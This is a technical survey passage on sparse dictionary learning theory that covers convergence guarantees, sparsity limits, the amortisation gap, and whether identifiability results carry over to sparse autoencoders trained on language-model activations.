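The theorem's constants rule out dictionaries of ordinary size. It guarantees that the error bound halves in each round only if √d exceeds 50,100 μ₁k³. Since μ₁ can't be below 1, even k = 1 requires more than 2.5 billion dimensions. In practice, the method works under much weaker conditions. Agarwal and colleagues ran it with d = 100, m = 200 and k = 3, starting about 34 degrees from the true atoms, and the error fell to about one part in a million. That start was more than 10,000 times as far away as the theorem allows. They also found that the number of samples needed grew in proportion to m, rather than m².

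### Wider basins

A radius of 1/k² is small partly because L1 minimisation is sensitive to errors in the dictionary. Arora, Ge and colleagues (2015), in *Simple, Efficient, and Neural Algorithms for Sparse Coding*, replaced it with a single matrix product. If every nonzero weight is at least C in absolute value, their algorithm computes

$$z = \text{threshold}_{C/2}(D^{\top}x), \qquad D \leftarrow D + \eta\;\text{mean}\big[(x-Dz)\,\text{sign}(z)^{\top}\big]$$

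where the threshold sets entries below C/2 to zero and η is the step size. Instead of solving for the best dictionary, the algorithm takes one small step towards it.

Arora and colleagues prove that alternating minimisation converges from any start whose atoms are within order 1/log d of the true ones, provided the starting dictionary as a whole isn't too far off. Their result allows k up to order √d/(μ log d), where μ/√d is the coherence of the true dictionary. This bound on k is within a logarithmic factor of the limit that coherence sets for finding codes even when D is known.

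The proof compares the algorithm with an easier problem. If the true codes were known, the squared error would be a convex function of D with a single minimum at the true dictionary. The algorithm doesn't know those codes, but near the true dictionary the threshold almost always finds the right atoms with the right signs. That is enough to make each step point roughly towards the same minimum. On average, the step moves atom $b_j$ in the direction

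$$a_j - \langle a_j,b_j\rangle\, b_j$$

plus an error of order k/d. Because of this error, the algorithm stops improving a short distance from the truth, though a more elaborate version almost eliminates the gap.

The limit on k comes from the step that estimates the codes. When k is above about √d, the overlaps between atoms add up to more than the weights the threshold is supposed to detect. Arora and colleagues note that if the correct supports and signs were given, the dictionary update would still make progress with k almost as large as d, up to logarithmic factors.

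Chatterji and Bartlett (2017), in *Alternating minimization for dictionary learning*, keep L1 minimisation but use a version designed to tolerate errors in D. They follow it with an ordinary gradient step on the squared error, and their bound on the error falls by an eighth in each round. The method allows k up to order √d and any number of atoms that is polynomial in d. No entry of the starting D can be off by more than 1/(4000M²k), where M > 1 bounds the weights. The method also requires k to be at most √d/(2000M²), so even k = 2 needs at least 16 million dimensions.

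Chatterji and Bartlett first published this result at the NIPS conference, where they wrongly claimed that it held from a random start. Their corrected 2019 version requires a good start, so the theorem does not cover random seeds.

Ruetz and Schnass (2023), in *Convergence of alternating minimisation algorithms for dictionary learning*, give the most useful description of which starting points work. They analyse the least-squares update above and a close relative of the K-SVD algorithm, both with codes found by thresholding. Both converge from any starting point within order 1/log m of the true dictionary. Their result also allows some atoms to be much rarer than others, although rare atoms require more data. The earlier theorems assume that all atoms are about equally common.

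Ruetz and Schnass also prove convergence from distant starts, with atoms almost perpendicular to the true ones, as long as it is clear which starting atom belongs to which true one. The smallest cosine between a starting atom and its own true atom must exceed every cosine between a starting atom and another true atom by a factor of order log m. The starting atoms also mustn't overlap too much with one another.

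Without a clear pairing between starting atoms and true atoms, alternating minimisation can get stuck. Let the true atoms be (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), with one sample along each and k = 1. Suppose the starting atoms are (1, 0), (0.8, −0.6) and (0.28, 0.96). The sample (1, 0) is closest to the first starting atom, and both other samples are closest to the third. After one round the third atom becomes (0.31, 0.95), almost exactly halfway between the two samples it represents, and it stays between them from then on. The second atom is never used, even though the data determine where it should be.

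Ruetz and Schnass doubt that anyone can remove the pairing condition entirely for overcomplete dictionaries. They point to a known way to construct starting dictionaries that have low coherence but lead both algorithms to a wrong local minimum.

### Finding a start inside the basin

Alternating minimisation needs good atoms to find the codes and good codes to find the atoms. Arora, Ge and Moitra (2014), in *New Algorithms for Learning Incoherent and Overcomplete Dictionaries*, and Agarwal, Anandkumar and Netrapalli (2013), in *A Clustering Approach to Learn Sparsely-Used Overcomplete Dictionaries*, independently got around this circularity by first working out which samples share an atom, without knowing any of the atoms.

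The test is the inner product of two samples. If x has code z and x′ has code z′, then

$$\langle x,x'\rangle = \sum_{i,j} z_i z'_j \langle a_i,a_j\rangle$$

In the inner product of two samples, a shared atom contributes the product of its two weights, which is ±1 if all weights are ±1. Each pair of different atoms contributes a cosine of about 1/√d in magnitude. There are about k² such pairs, but their signs are random, so their sum is typically about k/√d. If this sum is much smaller than 1, a large inner product means that the samples share an atom.

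With d = 768 and k = 5, the unrelated pairs add up to about 0.18, so a shared atom stands out. With k = 40 they add up to about 1.4, and the test no longer works. The test also requires the random signs. If all the weights were positive and the atoms tended to point in similar directions, the small terms would accumulate instead of cancelling.

The next step is to connect every pair of samples that passes the test and look for groups of samples that all share one atom. This is harder than ordinary clustering because each sample belongs to k groups. Three samples can also all be connected without an atom common to all three, for instance if the first and second share one atom, the second and third share another, and the first and third share yet another.

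The clustering method of Agarwal and colleagues deals with this by taking two connected samples and collecting all the samples connected to both. It divides these into pairs and checks whether more than 61 in 64 of the pairs are connected. If so, nearly all of the samples probably share one atom, and a singular value decomposition finds that atom as the direction in which the samples vary most. Arora, Ge and Moitra use a similar test on groups of three or more samples.

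Clustering gives a rough dictionary, which alternating minimisation can then refine. The combined guarantee holds only when k is small enough for both steps. If the clustering method of Agarwal and colleagues has to produce a starting dictionary within 1/k² of the true one, k can be at most of order $d^{1/9}$ or $m^{1/8}$, whichever is smaller. With the method of Arora, Ge and Moitra, the alternating steps again limit k to order $d^{1/6}$. The 2015 algorithm of Arora and colleagues includes its own method for finding a starting dictionary, which works up to the same k as the rest of the algorithm and doesn't need m as an input.

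### Methods that need no start

When the dictionary is square (m = d), *Exact Recovery of Sparsely-Used Dictionaries* (Spielman, Wang and Wright, 2012) avoids both the clustering and the alternation by looking for the rows of Z instead of the columns of D. A row of Z lists how much one atom contributes to each sample. Any weighted sum of the rows of X is also a weighted sum of the rows of Z, and a sum of several rows of Z almost always has more nonzero entries than a single row. The sparsest vectors one can make from the rows of X are therefore the rows of Z.

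Spielman and colleagues find these vectors by solving a series of linear programs. The programs are convex, so there is no starting point to choose. The method works for k up to order √d, given about d² log² d samples. They also prove that on the order of d log d random samples determine a square dictionary uniquely. For d = 768, that is about 5,000 samples if the unknown constant is one, far fewer than the general uniqueness theorems require. The proof assumes random supports and rules out only alternative dictionaries whose atoms are used no more often than the most common true atom.

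This approach doesn't extend to overcomplete dictionaries. With more than d atoms, Z has more rows than X, so combining rows of X generally can't isolate a row of Z.

*Simple Alternating Minimization Provably Solves Complete Dictionary Learning* (2022) returns to alternation for square dictionaries. It allows up to one weight in 144 to be nonzero, so k can grow in proportion to d. Its main theorem covers dictionaries with perpendicular atoms and still requires a starting point within order 1/log d of the true dictionary, measured over the whole dictionary at once. An extended version of the algorithm handles other square dictionaries.

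*Dictionary Learning for the Almost-Linear Sparsity Regime* (Novikov and White, 2022) gives a method for overcomplete dictionaries that works beyond the √d sparsity limit without a good initial estimate of the dictionary. The method picks one sample and weights all the others by their inner products with it, without deciding whether any particular pair shares an atom. Samples that share an atom with the chosen sample get slightly more weight on average, so the weighted data vary more in the directions of that sample's k atoms. With enough samples, the k directions of greatest variance span nearly the same subspace as those atoms.

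Repeating this for other samples gives many such subspaces, and their intersections give the atoms, as in Hillar and Sommer's uniqueness proof. Novikov and White prove that this method works for k up to about $d/\log^6 d$ in high enough dimensions. When k is close to this limit, the method may need on the order of d⁴ samples, ignoring logarithms, which is about 350 billion for d = 768.

### How sparse must the data be?

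The table gives the largest k that each result allows when d = 768 and m = 4,096, or m = 768 for square dictionaries. These are rough calculations that use natural logarithms and set μ and every unspecified constant to one.

| Result | Dictionary | Order of largest k | Example | Start required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spielman and colleagues | Square | √d | 28 | None |
| Agarwal and colleagues, clustering | Overcomplete | $d^{1/4}$ or $m^{1/4}$ | 5 | None |
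| Arora, Ge and Moitra, clustering | Overcomplete | √d/(μ log d) or just under √m | 4 | None |
| Agarwal and colleagues, alternating | Overcomplete | $d^{1/6}$ | 3 | Within 1/k² |
| Arora and colleagues, 2015 | Overcomplete | √d/(μ log d) | 4 | Within 1/log d |
| Chatterji and Bartlett | Overcomplete | √d | 28 | Each entry within 1/k |
| *Simple Alternating Minimization* | Square | d/144 | 5 | Within 1/log d |
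| Novikov and White | Overcomplete | Just under $d/\log^6 d$ | Below 1 | None |
| Ruetz and Schnass | Overcomplete | d/log m | 92 | Within 1/log m, or clearly paired |

Where two limits appear, the smaller one applies. The last row assumes equally common atoms that spread evenly over all dimensions.

The example shows that orders of growth can be misleading. Novikov and White's limit grows the fastest of those that don't require a starting estimate, but the logarithm to the sixth power makes it smaller than 1 in 768 dimensions. If the constant is one, it doesn't overtake √d until d is about 10²⁰. Their theorem is important because it shows that efficient recovery is possible beyond √d, but it guarantees nothing for dictionaries of this size.

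Among these results, only Ruetz and Schnass's limit on k is above 40, a typical value for an SAE, but with its explicit constants their theorem does not cover this example either. Suppose all the weights have the same size, the atoms are equally common, and the target accuracy is 0.0005. Even if the theorem's constants are as large as the paper allows, it requires the true dictionary to have a coherence of at most 0.00016. No set of 4,096 atoms in 768 dimensions can have a coherence below 0.033.

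Proofs of this kind often have constants much larger than necessary, so recovery may still succeed when the conditions aren't met. But there is some evidence that the √d limit is real for simple methods. Arora and colleagues report that alternating minimisation doesn't appear to work much beyond their limit in experiments either, and Spielman and colleagues prove that algorithms like theirs fail once k reaches order √(d log d).

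### How far away is a random start?

The same example shows how far a random start is from these basins. None of the papers makes this calculation, which again sets the hidden constants to one. With k = 40, the radius 1/k² is about 0.0006, and the wider radii 1/log m and 1/log d are about 0.12 and 0.15.

For comparison, two perpendicular unit vectors are 1.41 apart. A random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.14 with the nearest of 4,096 true atoms, which puts them about 1.3 apart. That distance is roughly 2,000 times the radius 1/k² and nine times the radius 1/log d.

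Trying more seeds doesn't help. A start is inside the basin only if each of the 4,096 atoms has an initial direction within 0.15 of it, and the probability that a random direction in 768 dimensions is that close to even one of them is below 10⁻⁶⁰⁰.

Ruetz and Schnass's looser condition doesn't cover a random start either. It allows each starting atom to be almost any distance from its true atom, but the starting atom must be much closer to that true atom than to any other. For a random direction, the nearest true atom has a cosine of about 0.14 and the next nearest about 0.13. The condition requires a ratio between them of order log m, which is about 8. Ruetz and Schnass say that a random dictionary is unlikely to meet the condition.

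The explicit constants widen the gap. The basin of Agarwal and colleagues has a radius of 1/(2592k²), or about 0.0000002 for k = 40. The basin of Ruetz and Schnass has a radius of about 0.0007 under the same assumptions as before.

These results don't prove that random starts fail. A theorem gives a region in which the algorithm must succeed, but the algorithm may also succeed well outside it, as it did in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment. That experiment started from the output of their clustering method, though, and they describe a good start as crucial. Arora and colleagues write that simple alternating methods outperform the algorithms with guarantees, and work so well that practitioners regard sparse coding as solved. Random starts also did little harm in Jenatton and colleagues' experiments. Theory has not yet explained this success, so we can't use it to predict when the success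 will end.

### SAE training as a form of alternating minimisation

An SAE resembles the algorithm of Arora and colleagues more than the classical version. Both compute a code with one matrix product and a threshold, and both improve the dictionary in small steps that depend on the reconstruction error. For a fixed set of codes, the gradient of an SAE's squared error with respect to its decoder is

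$$-2\,(x-Dz)\,z^{\top}$$

averaged over the batch, after subtracting the offset b from x. This is the gradient that Chatterji and Bartlett use, and Arora and colleagues' step differs from it only in replacing z with its signs. An SAE that sees each activation once also gets new data at every step, as many of these theorems require.

The main difference is that Arora and colleagues compute codes with the transpose of the current dictionary, so better atoms immediately give better codes, while an SAE usually learns its encoder separately. A separate encoder can correct for some of the overlap between atoms, but its codes may stay poor for a while after the atoms improve. The thresholds also differ. A TopK SAE keeps exactly k entries however small they are, whereas the theorem relies on a fixed gap between zero and the smallest true weight.

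An SAE's positive weights are a problem here, as they were for the theorem of Gribonval and colleagues. Arora and colleagues need each atom's weight to average zero when the atom is active, so that the other atoms in a sample have little effect on its update. Novikov and White mention that if the samples are independent, subtracting one from another solves this. The differences have weights that are symmetric around zero, and they use at most twice as many atoms as a single sample. An SAE could use this remedy only if its codes could be negative.

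If the activations met the theorems' conditions, any two runs from different random seeds that entered the basin would converge to the same dictionary, so lasting disagreement would mean that at least one run had stayed outside it. The theorems don't establish how likely this is, because they don't cover the path from a random start to the basin.

The convergence theorems also treat recovery as all or nothing, while real SAEs share only some of their atoms across seeds. Ruetz and Schnass expect that a future theorem could cover partial convergence, where the atoms with a clear partner at the start converge closely to the truth even if the rest don't. That would help explain the partial overlap between runs, but probably not the whole pattern. If the random start alone decided which atoms converged, different runs would recover different ones, but about half of the atoms in Gerasimov and colleagues'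 GPT-2 SAEs reappeared in nearly every other run. Something about those atoms or the data must make them easy to find from almost any start, and none of the theorems identifies what it is.

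## Do the guarantees carry over to sparse autoencoders?

In the classical theorems, a solver searches for the code of each sample, or at least computes it from the current dictionary. An SAE instead computes the code with one learned matrix and a sparsifier such as TopK or ReLU, and the code's entries are usually nonnegative. The uniqueness theorems apply to any method that reproduces the data exactly with k atoms per sample, so they would cover an SAE that did this. But when m is larger than d, an ordinary encoder generally can't do this.

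### The amortisation gap

A solver solves a new optimisation problem for each activation, whereas an SAE learns a single function and applies it to all of them. Statisticians call this amortised inference, because most of the computation is done in advance, during training, but it makes the codes less accurate. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, define the amortisation gap as the difference between the codes an SAE computes and the best sparse codes for the same activations. The gap closes only if some encoder of the chosen type gives the best codes and training finds that encoder (*The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, 2026).

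O'Neill and colleagues prove that no encoder of the usual type can recover every sparse code. Their theorem assumes that k is at least 2, m is larger than d, and the dictionary has the restricted isometry property, so a solver could recover the codes. Before the sparsifier, an SAE computes m numbers from the d entries of x. These numbers can vary in only d independent ways, and the sparsifier can't restore the missing dimensions.

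They illustrate this with three atoms in the plane and k = 2. The example is a slightly unfair test of the SAE, because three vectors in a plane are always linearly dependent and even a perfect solver couldn't tell some codes apart. For k = 2, an overcomplete dictionary needs at least four dimensions to have unique codes. One such dictionary consists of the unit vectors along the four coordinate axes and (½, ½, ½, ½). Its only linear dependence involves all five atoms, so its spark is 5 and every 2-sparse code is unique.

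An encoder for this dictionary needs a row that returns the weight of the fifth atom. When a sample combines the first and fifth atoms, the row's output must not change with the first atom's weight, so the row must give zero on the first axis. It must give zero on the other three axes for the same reason. But the fifth atom is half the sum of the four axes, so the row also gives zero on the fifth atom, when it should give 1.

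The errors can be large enough to change the support. Suppose the encoder is the transposed dictionary and the sample is (1, 0.8, 0, 0), with weight 1 on the first atom and 0.8 on the second. The five inner products are 1, 0.8, 0, 0 and 0.9, so TopK picks the first and fifth atoms. A solver that tried all ten pairs of atoms would find the exact code.

O'Neill and colleagues tested how much this matters on synthetic data with d = 8, m = 16 and k = 3. They scored each method by the mean correlation between true and estimated weights. When they trained encoders directly on the true codes, a network with a hidden layer of 1,024 units scored about 0.1 higher than the one-step encoder. The gap was larger with d = 200, m = 1,000 and k = 20. When they supplied the true dictionary but not the codes, networks with a hidden layer scored nearly 10 percent higher than the one-step encoder. The best method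 started from the SAE's code and improved it separately for each sample.

They then had each method learn the dictionary as well. Sparse coding, which solves for each code, beat the SAE by about 10 percent on both the codes and the dictionary, so a poor encoder can make the learned atoms worse too. Some of that lead may arise because half of the true weights were negative, and an encoder that ends in a ReLU can't return negative weights. But the networks with a hidden layer also ended in a ReLU, and they still learned a dictionary about 10 percent better than the SAE's.

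The difference was smaller on activations from layer 9 of GPT-2. With 16,896 atoms, an encoder with one hidden layer reduced the normalised squared error from 0.061 to 0.055 and used 31 active atoms per token instead of 36, but it left 22 percent of atoms dead instead of 11 percent. Each method learned its own dictionary, so these numbers don't isolate the encoder's effect. O'Neill and colleagues didn't compare seeds.

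### The round-trip argument

Song and colleagues argue that TopK SAEs can nevertheless meet the conditions of Hillar and Sommer's uniqueness theorem. They list three conditions:

1. Every code has exactly k active atoms, which TopK enforces.
2. The reconstruction error is close to zero on sufficiently varied data.
3. Encoding Dz approximately returns z, for every k-sparse code z. They call this the round trip.

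In an appendix they prove that an exact round trip implies the spark condition. Suppose two different k-sparse codes z and z′ give the same vector x. The encoder returns only one code for x, but the round trip requires that code to equal both z and z′, which is impossible. So all k-sparse codes are unique, and the spark is larger than 2k. Hillar and Sommer's theorem then implies that two SAEs that fit the same data exactly have the same atoms up to order and scale.

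Song and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can check whether real data is varied enough for the theorem. With m = 16,384 and k = 20, the version they use requires about $10^{133}$ codes. They also explain that encoding Dz must return z exactly if the SAE has zero error on the training data and every k-sparse code z is the encoding of some training sample.

Their proof is correct, but it doesn't ask whether an SAE can make an exact round trip. The following calculation, which isn't in their paper, shows that an ordinary SAE can't. Let the encoder be TopK(Wx), and let x = Dz, where z has positive weights on a set S of k atoms. For the round trip to succeed, TopK must keep exactly the entries in S, and each kept entry must equal the original weight:

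$$\sum_{j\in S}(WD)_{ij}\,z_j = z_i \quad\text{for every } i \in S$$

This has to hold for all positive weights, so $(WD)_{ii}$ must be 1 and $(WD)_{ij}$ must be 0 for every other atom j in S. If k is at least 2, every pair of atoms belongs to some S, so WD must be the m × m identity matrix, which has rank m. But W has only d columns, so WD has rank at most d, and an exact round trip is impossible whenever m is larger than d.

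Offsets don't help, because the offset of every active entry would have to be zero. ReLU and JumpReLU encoders have the same problem, since their active entries also depend linearly on the weights. The exception is k = 1, where no two atoms occur together. The transposed dictionary is then a perfect encoder if the atoms have length one and different directions.

The encoder in Song and colleagues' proof is the transposed dictionary. If two unit-length atoms have cosine similarity c and both have weight 1, the encoder returns 1 + c for each instead of 1. Recovering the original weights after decoding and encoding therefore requires every pair of atoms to be perpendicular, which is impossible in an overcomplete dictionary.

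Suppose the data contain every k-sparse combination of m true atoms, with m larger than d, and the true dictionary meets the spark condition. The calculation also shows that an ordinary SAE with the same m and k can't fit these data exactly. If it did, then by Hillar and Sommer's theorem its atoms and codes would be the true ones, and its round trip would be exact, which is impossible. So the theorem doesn't apply to the SAE, even though the data have only one dictionary.

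Real activations contain only some combinations of atoms, so the entries of WD have to be zero only for atoms that occur together. The encoder must still rank every active atom above every inactive one.

### What an approximate round trip can show

Song and colleagues ask only for an approximate round trip in practice, but their proof covers only an exact one. It is possible to extend it. Suppose that, for every k-sparse z, the encoder returns Dz to within a fraction τ of the length of z. If the spark condition failed, two codes z and z′ with no atoms in common would give the same vector. The encoder's single answer would have to lie within τ‖z‖ of one and τ‖z′‖ of the other, so

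$$\sqrt{\|z\|^2+\|z'\|^2} = \|z-z'\| \le \tau\,(\|z\|+\|z'\|) \le \tau\sqrt{2}\,\sqrt{\|z\|^2+\|z'\|^2}$$

This is impossible if τ is below 1/√2, or about 0.71. So even a fairly inaccurate encoder could be enough to prove that codes are unique. If the codes are nonnegative, the same argument proves uniqueness among nonnegative codes.

The bound must hold for every k-sparse code, but a test on data covers only the codes that the encoder produces. An SAE with zero error always passes such a test, because its reconstruction is the original vector, so encoding it again gives the same code. Suppose a vector has two valid codes, as (1, 1, 0) did in an earlier example. An encoder that always returns the first will pass, and the test won't detect the second.

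A dictionary can also fail the test and still have unique codes. The five-atom dictionary in the example meets the spark condition, but its transpose changed the code by 94 percent of its length. Codes can also be unstable under noise despite a perfect round trip, as with the earlier pair of atoms one degree apart when k = 1.

We can also use the lower bound on coherence given earlier to estimate how accurate the best ordinary encoder could be. If the diagonal entries of WD are all 1 and its rank is at most d, the root mean square of the other entries is at least that bound, which is 0.033 for d = 768 and m = 4,096. With 40 active atoms of similar weight, random supports and random signs, the other 39 atoms then add an error of about 20 percent to the encoder's estimate of each weight. Letting the encoder shrink its estimates a little barely changes this figure.

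### Can a poor encoder learn a good dictionary?

A good dictionary can be learned even when the codes are imperfect. The convergence theorem of Arora and colleagues, for example, requires only that the codes have the right supports and signs. In Song and colleagues' small synthetic test, a TopK SAE recovered the features almost exactly, with a mean cosine of 0.97, although by the estimate above even the best encoder would get each weight wrong by roughly a third. The test supports their conclusion that TopK SAEs can recover a dictionary, but their round-trip argument can't explain the recovery.

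In the same test, the ReLU SAE rose to 0.72 during training and then fell back to 0.63. Two random sets of 16 directions in eight dimensions would score roughly 0.6, so the ReLU SAE recovered almost nothing, perhaps because it couldn't represent the negative weights. The TopK SAE may not have been able to either, since Song and colleagues describe TopK as typically following a ReLU.

TopK did much worse in a larger test by Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025), from *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*. They generated 100,000 samples from 100 features in 80 dimensions, with k = 5 and nonnegative weights, and gave the SAE one atom per feature. The mean cosine similarity was 0.479 between learned and true features and 0.572 between features learned from different seeds, so the runs were more similar to each other than to the truth.

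Wang and colleagues made some features much more common than others, which may partly explain the low score, but even the rarest should appear in more than 500 samples. The low score also can't be due to the SAE needing two atoms per feature, because the weights were nonnegative. Recovery evidently depends on more than the spark condition, which a random dictionary like theirs meets with probability one.

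Wang and colleagues also give a recovery theorem that avoids the round trip by allowing any function as the encoder. According to the theorem, a global minimum of their modified loss recovers the true atoms whenever the true dictionary meets the spark condition. But they infer that the dictionary is unique from the spark condition alone, with no condition on the data, and the nine points of Cohen and Gillis show that this inference can fail. Even with enough data, an ordinary encoder couldn't reach the zero error that the proof relies on.

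### When must two runs nearly agree?

Nelson and colleagues avoid the assumption of zero error. Their definition compares two independently trained SAEs with encoders f and f′ and dictionaries D and D′. The SAE is nearly identifiable if, with unlimited data, some reordering of the atoms with possible sign changes, Π, satisfies

$$\|f(x)-\Pi f'(x)\| \le \varepsilon_z \quad\text{and}\quad \|D-D'\Pi^{\top}\| \le \varepsilon_D$$

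for almost every x. The same Π has to work for the atoms and for all the codes. Any two SAEs with bounded codes meet this definition if the tolerances are large enough, so it says something only when they are small. It also doesn't mention a true dictionary. Nelson and colleagues chose this deliberately, because experimenters can measure agreement between runs on real activations but can't measure recovery.

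Their first theorem is the earlier result that a fixed dictionary can leave the codes ambiguous. The proof uses a dictionary whose m atoms all lie in a k-dimensional subspace. Two different sets of k atoms can each reproduce every point in the subspace, where the second set replaces two atoms from the first with two others in the same plane. For any encoder, one of these sets gives another encoder that is equally accurate but has different supports.

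This is an extreme case, and such a dictionary would be useless for real activations. With k = 40 and d = 768, all reconstructions would lie in 40 of the 768 dimensions, and the alternative encoder would use the same 40 atoms for every input and leave the rest dead.

Nelson and colleagues' second theorem gives conditions under which two runs must nearly agree. The main condition, which they call approximate RIP, relaxes the restricted isometry property. It requires the same bounds on the length of Dz, with a constant δ below 1, but only when z uses atoms from the supports of two codes that actually occur. This resembles Garfinkle and Hillar's weaker version of the spark condition, which also considers only pairs of supports in the data, but approximate RIP also quantifies how close the atoms are to being dependent.

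The theorem also needs varied data. For every atom, there must be two supports that have only that atom in common. The codes with a given support must fill a region of positive volume, so that they don't all lie near a smaller subspace. Both SAEs must also reconstruct every input to within ε, which is much stricter than requiring a small average error.

The proof uses the same geometric argument as Hillar and Sommer's, but allows for error. If k sufficiently varied samples share a support in the first run and also in the second, and the error is small, then the atoms in the two supports must span nearly the same subspace. If two supports from the first run have exactly one atom in common, the matching supports in the second run must also have exactly one atom in common, and the two shared atoms must point in nearly the same direction.

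An earlier version of the proof had a gap at the first step. It assumed that each support in the first run had k varied samples, but those samples might have different supports in the second run, as in the nine-point example. Nelson and colleagues found the gap after the paper was accepted, while translating the proof into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. They replaced the assumption with the one about positive volume. Lean has checked the main argument, but not the step that derives a suitable batch of samples from the new assumption.

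### How small must the error be?

Let ζ measure how varied the k samples are. It is the smallest singular value of the matrix of their codes, and it can't exceed the length of the longest of those codes. The theorem applies if

$$\varepsilon \le \frac{\zeta\,(1-\delta)\,\alpha}{8\sqrt{k}\,(\alpha+2)}, \qquad \alpha = \sqrt{1-\Big(\frac{2\delta}{1+\delta}\Big)^2}$$

Two supports of 40 atoms would give 80 atoms in total. For 80 random atoms in 768 dimensions, δ is about 0.75, so the error must be below about 0.001ζ. Even if the samples are as varied as possible and their codes have length one, the squared error can be at most about one millionth.

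The value of ζ that the proof guarantees is much smaller. The second run might use any of the roughly $10^{96}$ sets of 40 atoms from 4,096, and the proof shows only that at least one of these sets covers at least an equal share of the volume. The formulas then give a ζ of less than $10^{-3900}$ times the upper limit on the length of a code. Real batches are probably far more varied than that, but the theorem can't be used to certify an SAE of ordinary size.

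When the theorem applies, each atom is within ½√(1 − δ) of its partner, so their cosine is at least 0.875. If two SAEs have a mean matched cosine of 0.8, then at least one of the theorem's conditions fails.

Approximate RIP is easier to measure than ordinary RIP, but the measurement uses an average. For a set of active atoms, Nelson and colleagues compute the mean squared difference between 1 and the eigenvalues of the matrix of inner products. With unit-length atoms, this equals the sum of an atom's squared cosines with the others, averaged over the set. For 80 random atoms in 768 dimensions, it is only about 0.10, but the theorem depends on δ, the largest difference between an eigenvalue and 1, which is 0.75.

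### Testing the encoder on synthetic data

Nelson and colleagues tested these ideas on noiseless data from 4,096 unit-length features in 768 dimensions, with k = 40. In one version the features were independent random directions. In the other, they came from a mixture of Gaussians, which places some of them close together. The researchers compared four SAEs with 4,096 atoms each:

- TopK is the standard version with nonnegative weights.
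- AbsTopK keeps the 40 entries that are largest in absolute value, so weights can be negative.
- iSAE adds a penalty to AbsTopK that favours approximate RIP.
- iSAE-ME also replaces the one-step encoder with five steps.

They also computed codes from each learned dictionary with orthogonal matching pursuit (OMP). This greedy method picks the atom that best matches the remaining error, refits all the weights, and repeats until it has k atoms. The table compares runs with different seeds. Overlap is the same measure of shared active atoms used earlier for Pythia-160M.

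| Features | SAE | Squared error | Mean matched cosine | Overlap, SAE encoder | Overlap, OMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | TopK | 0.447 | 0.606 | 0.113 | 0.172 |
| Random | AbsTopK | 0.318 | 0.935 | 0.487 | 0.914 |
| Random | iSAE | 0.318 | 0.933 | 0.487 | 0.913 |
| Random | iSAE-ME | 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.997 |
| Mixture | TopK | 0.357 | 0.633 | 0.149 | 0.250 |
| Mixture | AbsTopK | 0.303 | 0.804 | 0.393 | 0.675 |
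| Mixture | iSAE | 0.319 | 0.843 | 0.497 | 0.706 |
| Mixture | iSAE-ME | 0.040 | 0.932 | 0.873 | 0.877 |

The clearest evidence of an amortisation gap is the AbsTopK result on random features. The dictionaries from different seeds nearly match, and about 38 of the 40 active atoms agree with OMP, but only about 26 agree with the SAEs' own encoders. The dictionaries are the same in both cases, so the difference comes from the encoders.

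This happened even though the data were unusually easy. For each sample, Nelson and colleagues drew 4,096 Gaussian weights and kept the 40 largest in absolute value, nearly all of them above 2.5. Most of the theorems in the previous section work best with a clear gap between zero and the smallest weight. Even so, if we treat the overlaps between atoms as Gaussian noise, the transposed true dictionary would pick about five wrong atoms out of 40.

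The five-step encoder removes this limitation by correcting its own errors. Each step computes

$$z_{\text{new}} = \text{AbsTopK}\big(Sz + W(x-b)\big)$$

starting from z = 0, where S is another learned matrix. If S equals I − WD and the offset b is zero, the expression in brackets becomes z + W(x − Dz), so each step encodes whatever the previous code failed to reconstruct. Once the code is exact, the remaining error is zero and the code stops changing. WD no longer has to be the identity. The cost is that S has m² entries. At this size that is about 17 million, compared with about 6 million in the encoder and decoder together.

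With the better encoder, the matched cosine on random features also rose from 0.933 to 0.999, apparently because poor codes had made the atoms less accurate. The convergence theorems don't cover a random start at these values of d, m and k, yet all the runs seem to have reached the same dictionary. So local optima don't necessarily make runs disagree when the data are this favourable and the encoder is good enough.

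The poor results for TopK are harder to interpret. The true weights could be positive or negative, so a dictionary with nonnegative weights would need 8,192 atoms to represent all the features, twice as many as it had. The large improvement from TopK to AbsTopK shows how much such a mismatch can matter, and makes it more plausible that signs explain why ReLU failed in Song and colleagues' test. These results don't show that nonnegative SAEs fail on nonnegative data.

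The results don't support the idea that approximate RIP by itself makes runs agree. On random features, all four SAEs, including TopK, whose runs agreed least, had an average deviation of about 0.10, the value for random directions. On the mixture data, the penalty reduced the deviation from 0.229 to 0.095 and raised the overlap of the SAEs' codes from 0.393 to 0.497. Nelson and colleagues write that only OMP gained from the penalty there, but in their table the SAE gained more than OMP.

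However, iSAE-ME agreed best on the mixture data despite a high deviation of 0.230. This is probably because the true features are close together, so a dictionary that recovers them must also have a high deviation. The penalty pushes atoms apart and may move them away from the true features. This can help a weak encoder but would hurt one that can handle similar atoms.

### A recovery theorem for SAE training

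None of these arguments shows that training an SAE finds the true features. Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025) prove in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* that a new training method does find them, and believe this is the first such guarantee for SAEs. They assume that each activation is an exact sparse combination of unknown features with nonnegative weights. The number of features can exceed d but can grow only polynomially with it. The nonnegative weights make this model closer to real SAEs than the models in theorems that rely on random signs.

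Their SAE uses the same vector $w_j$ to encode and decode atom j:

$$\hat x = b + \sum_{j=1}^{m} s_j\, w_j\, \phi\big(w_j^{\top}(x-b)+c_j\big)$$

Here φ is an activation function such as ReLU, $s_j$ is an output scale and $c_j$ is the atom's offset. Chen and colleagues control sparsity with $c_j$ instead of an L1 penalty or TopK. They use a method they call bias adaptation, which adjusts this offset during training so that each atom is active rarely but doesn't become permanently inactive.

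The offset works as a threshold against interference. Suppose five features are active with weight 1 in 768 dimensions, and an atom points along one of them. The other four together typically add or subtract about 0.07. With an offset of −0.5, the atom still responds to its own feature, but interference alone hardly ever activates it. The offset also makes the output too small by 0.5, which the scale $s_j$ can roughly correct. The codes still aren't exact, but the theorem guarantees only the features, so it doesn't conflict with the limits on one-step encoders.

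Chen and colleagues prove that bias adaptation recovers all the features under specific conditions on the data and the training. They apply an improved variant, Group Bias Adaptation (GBA), to language models. In their summary, they attribute the guarantee to GBA, but in their fuller account they attribute the proof to the simpler algorithm.

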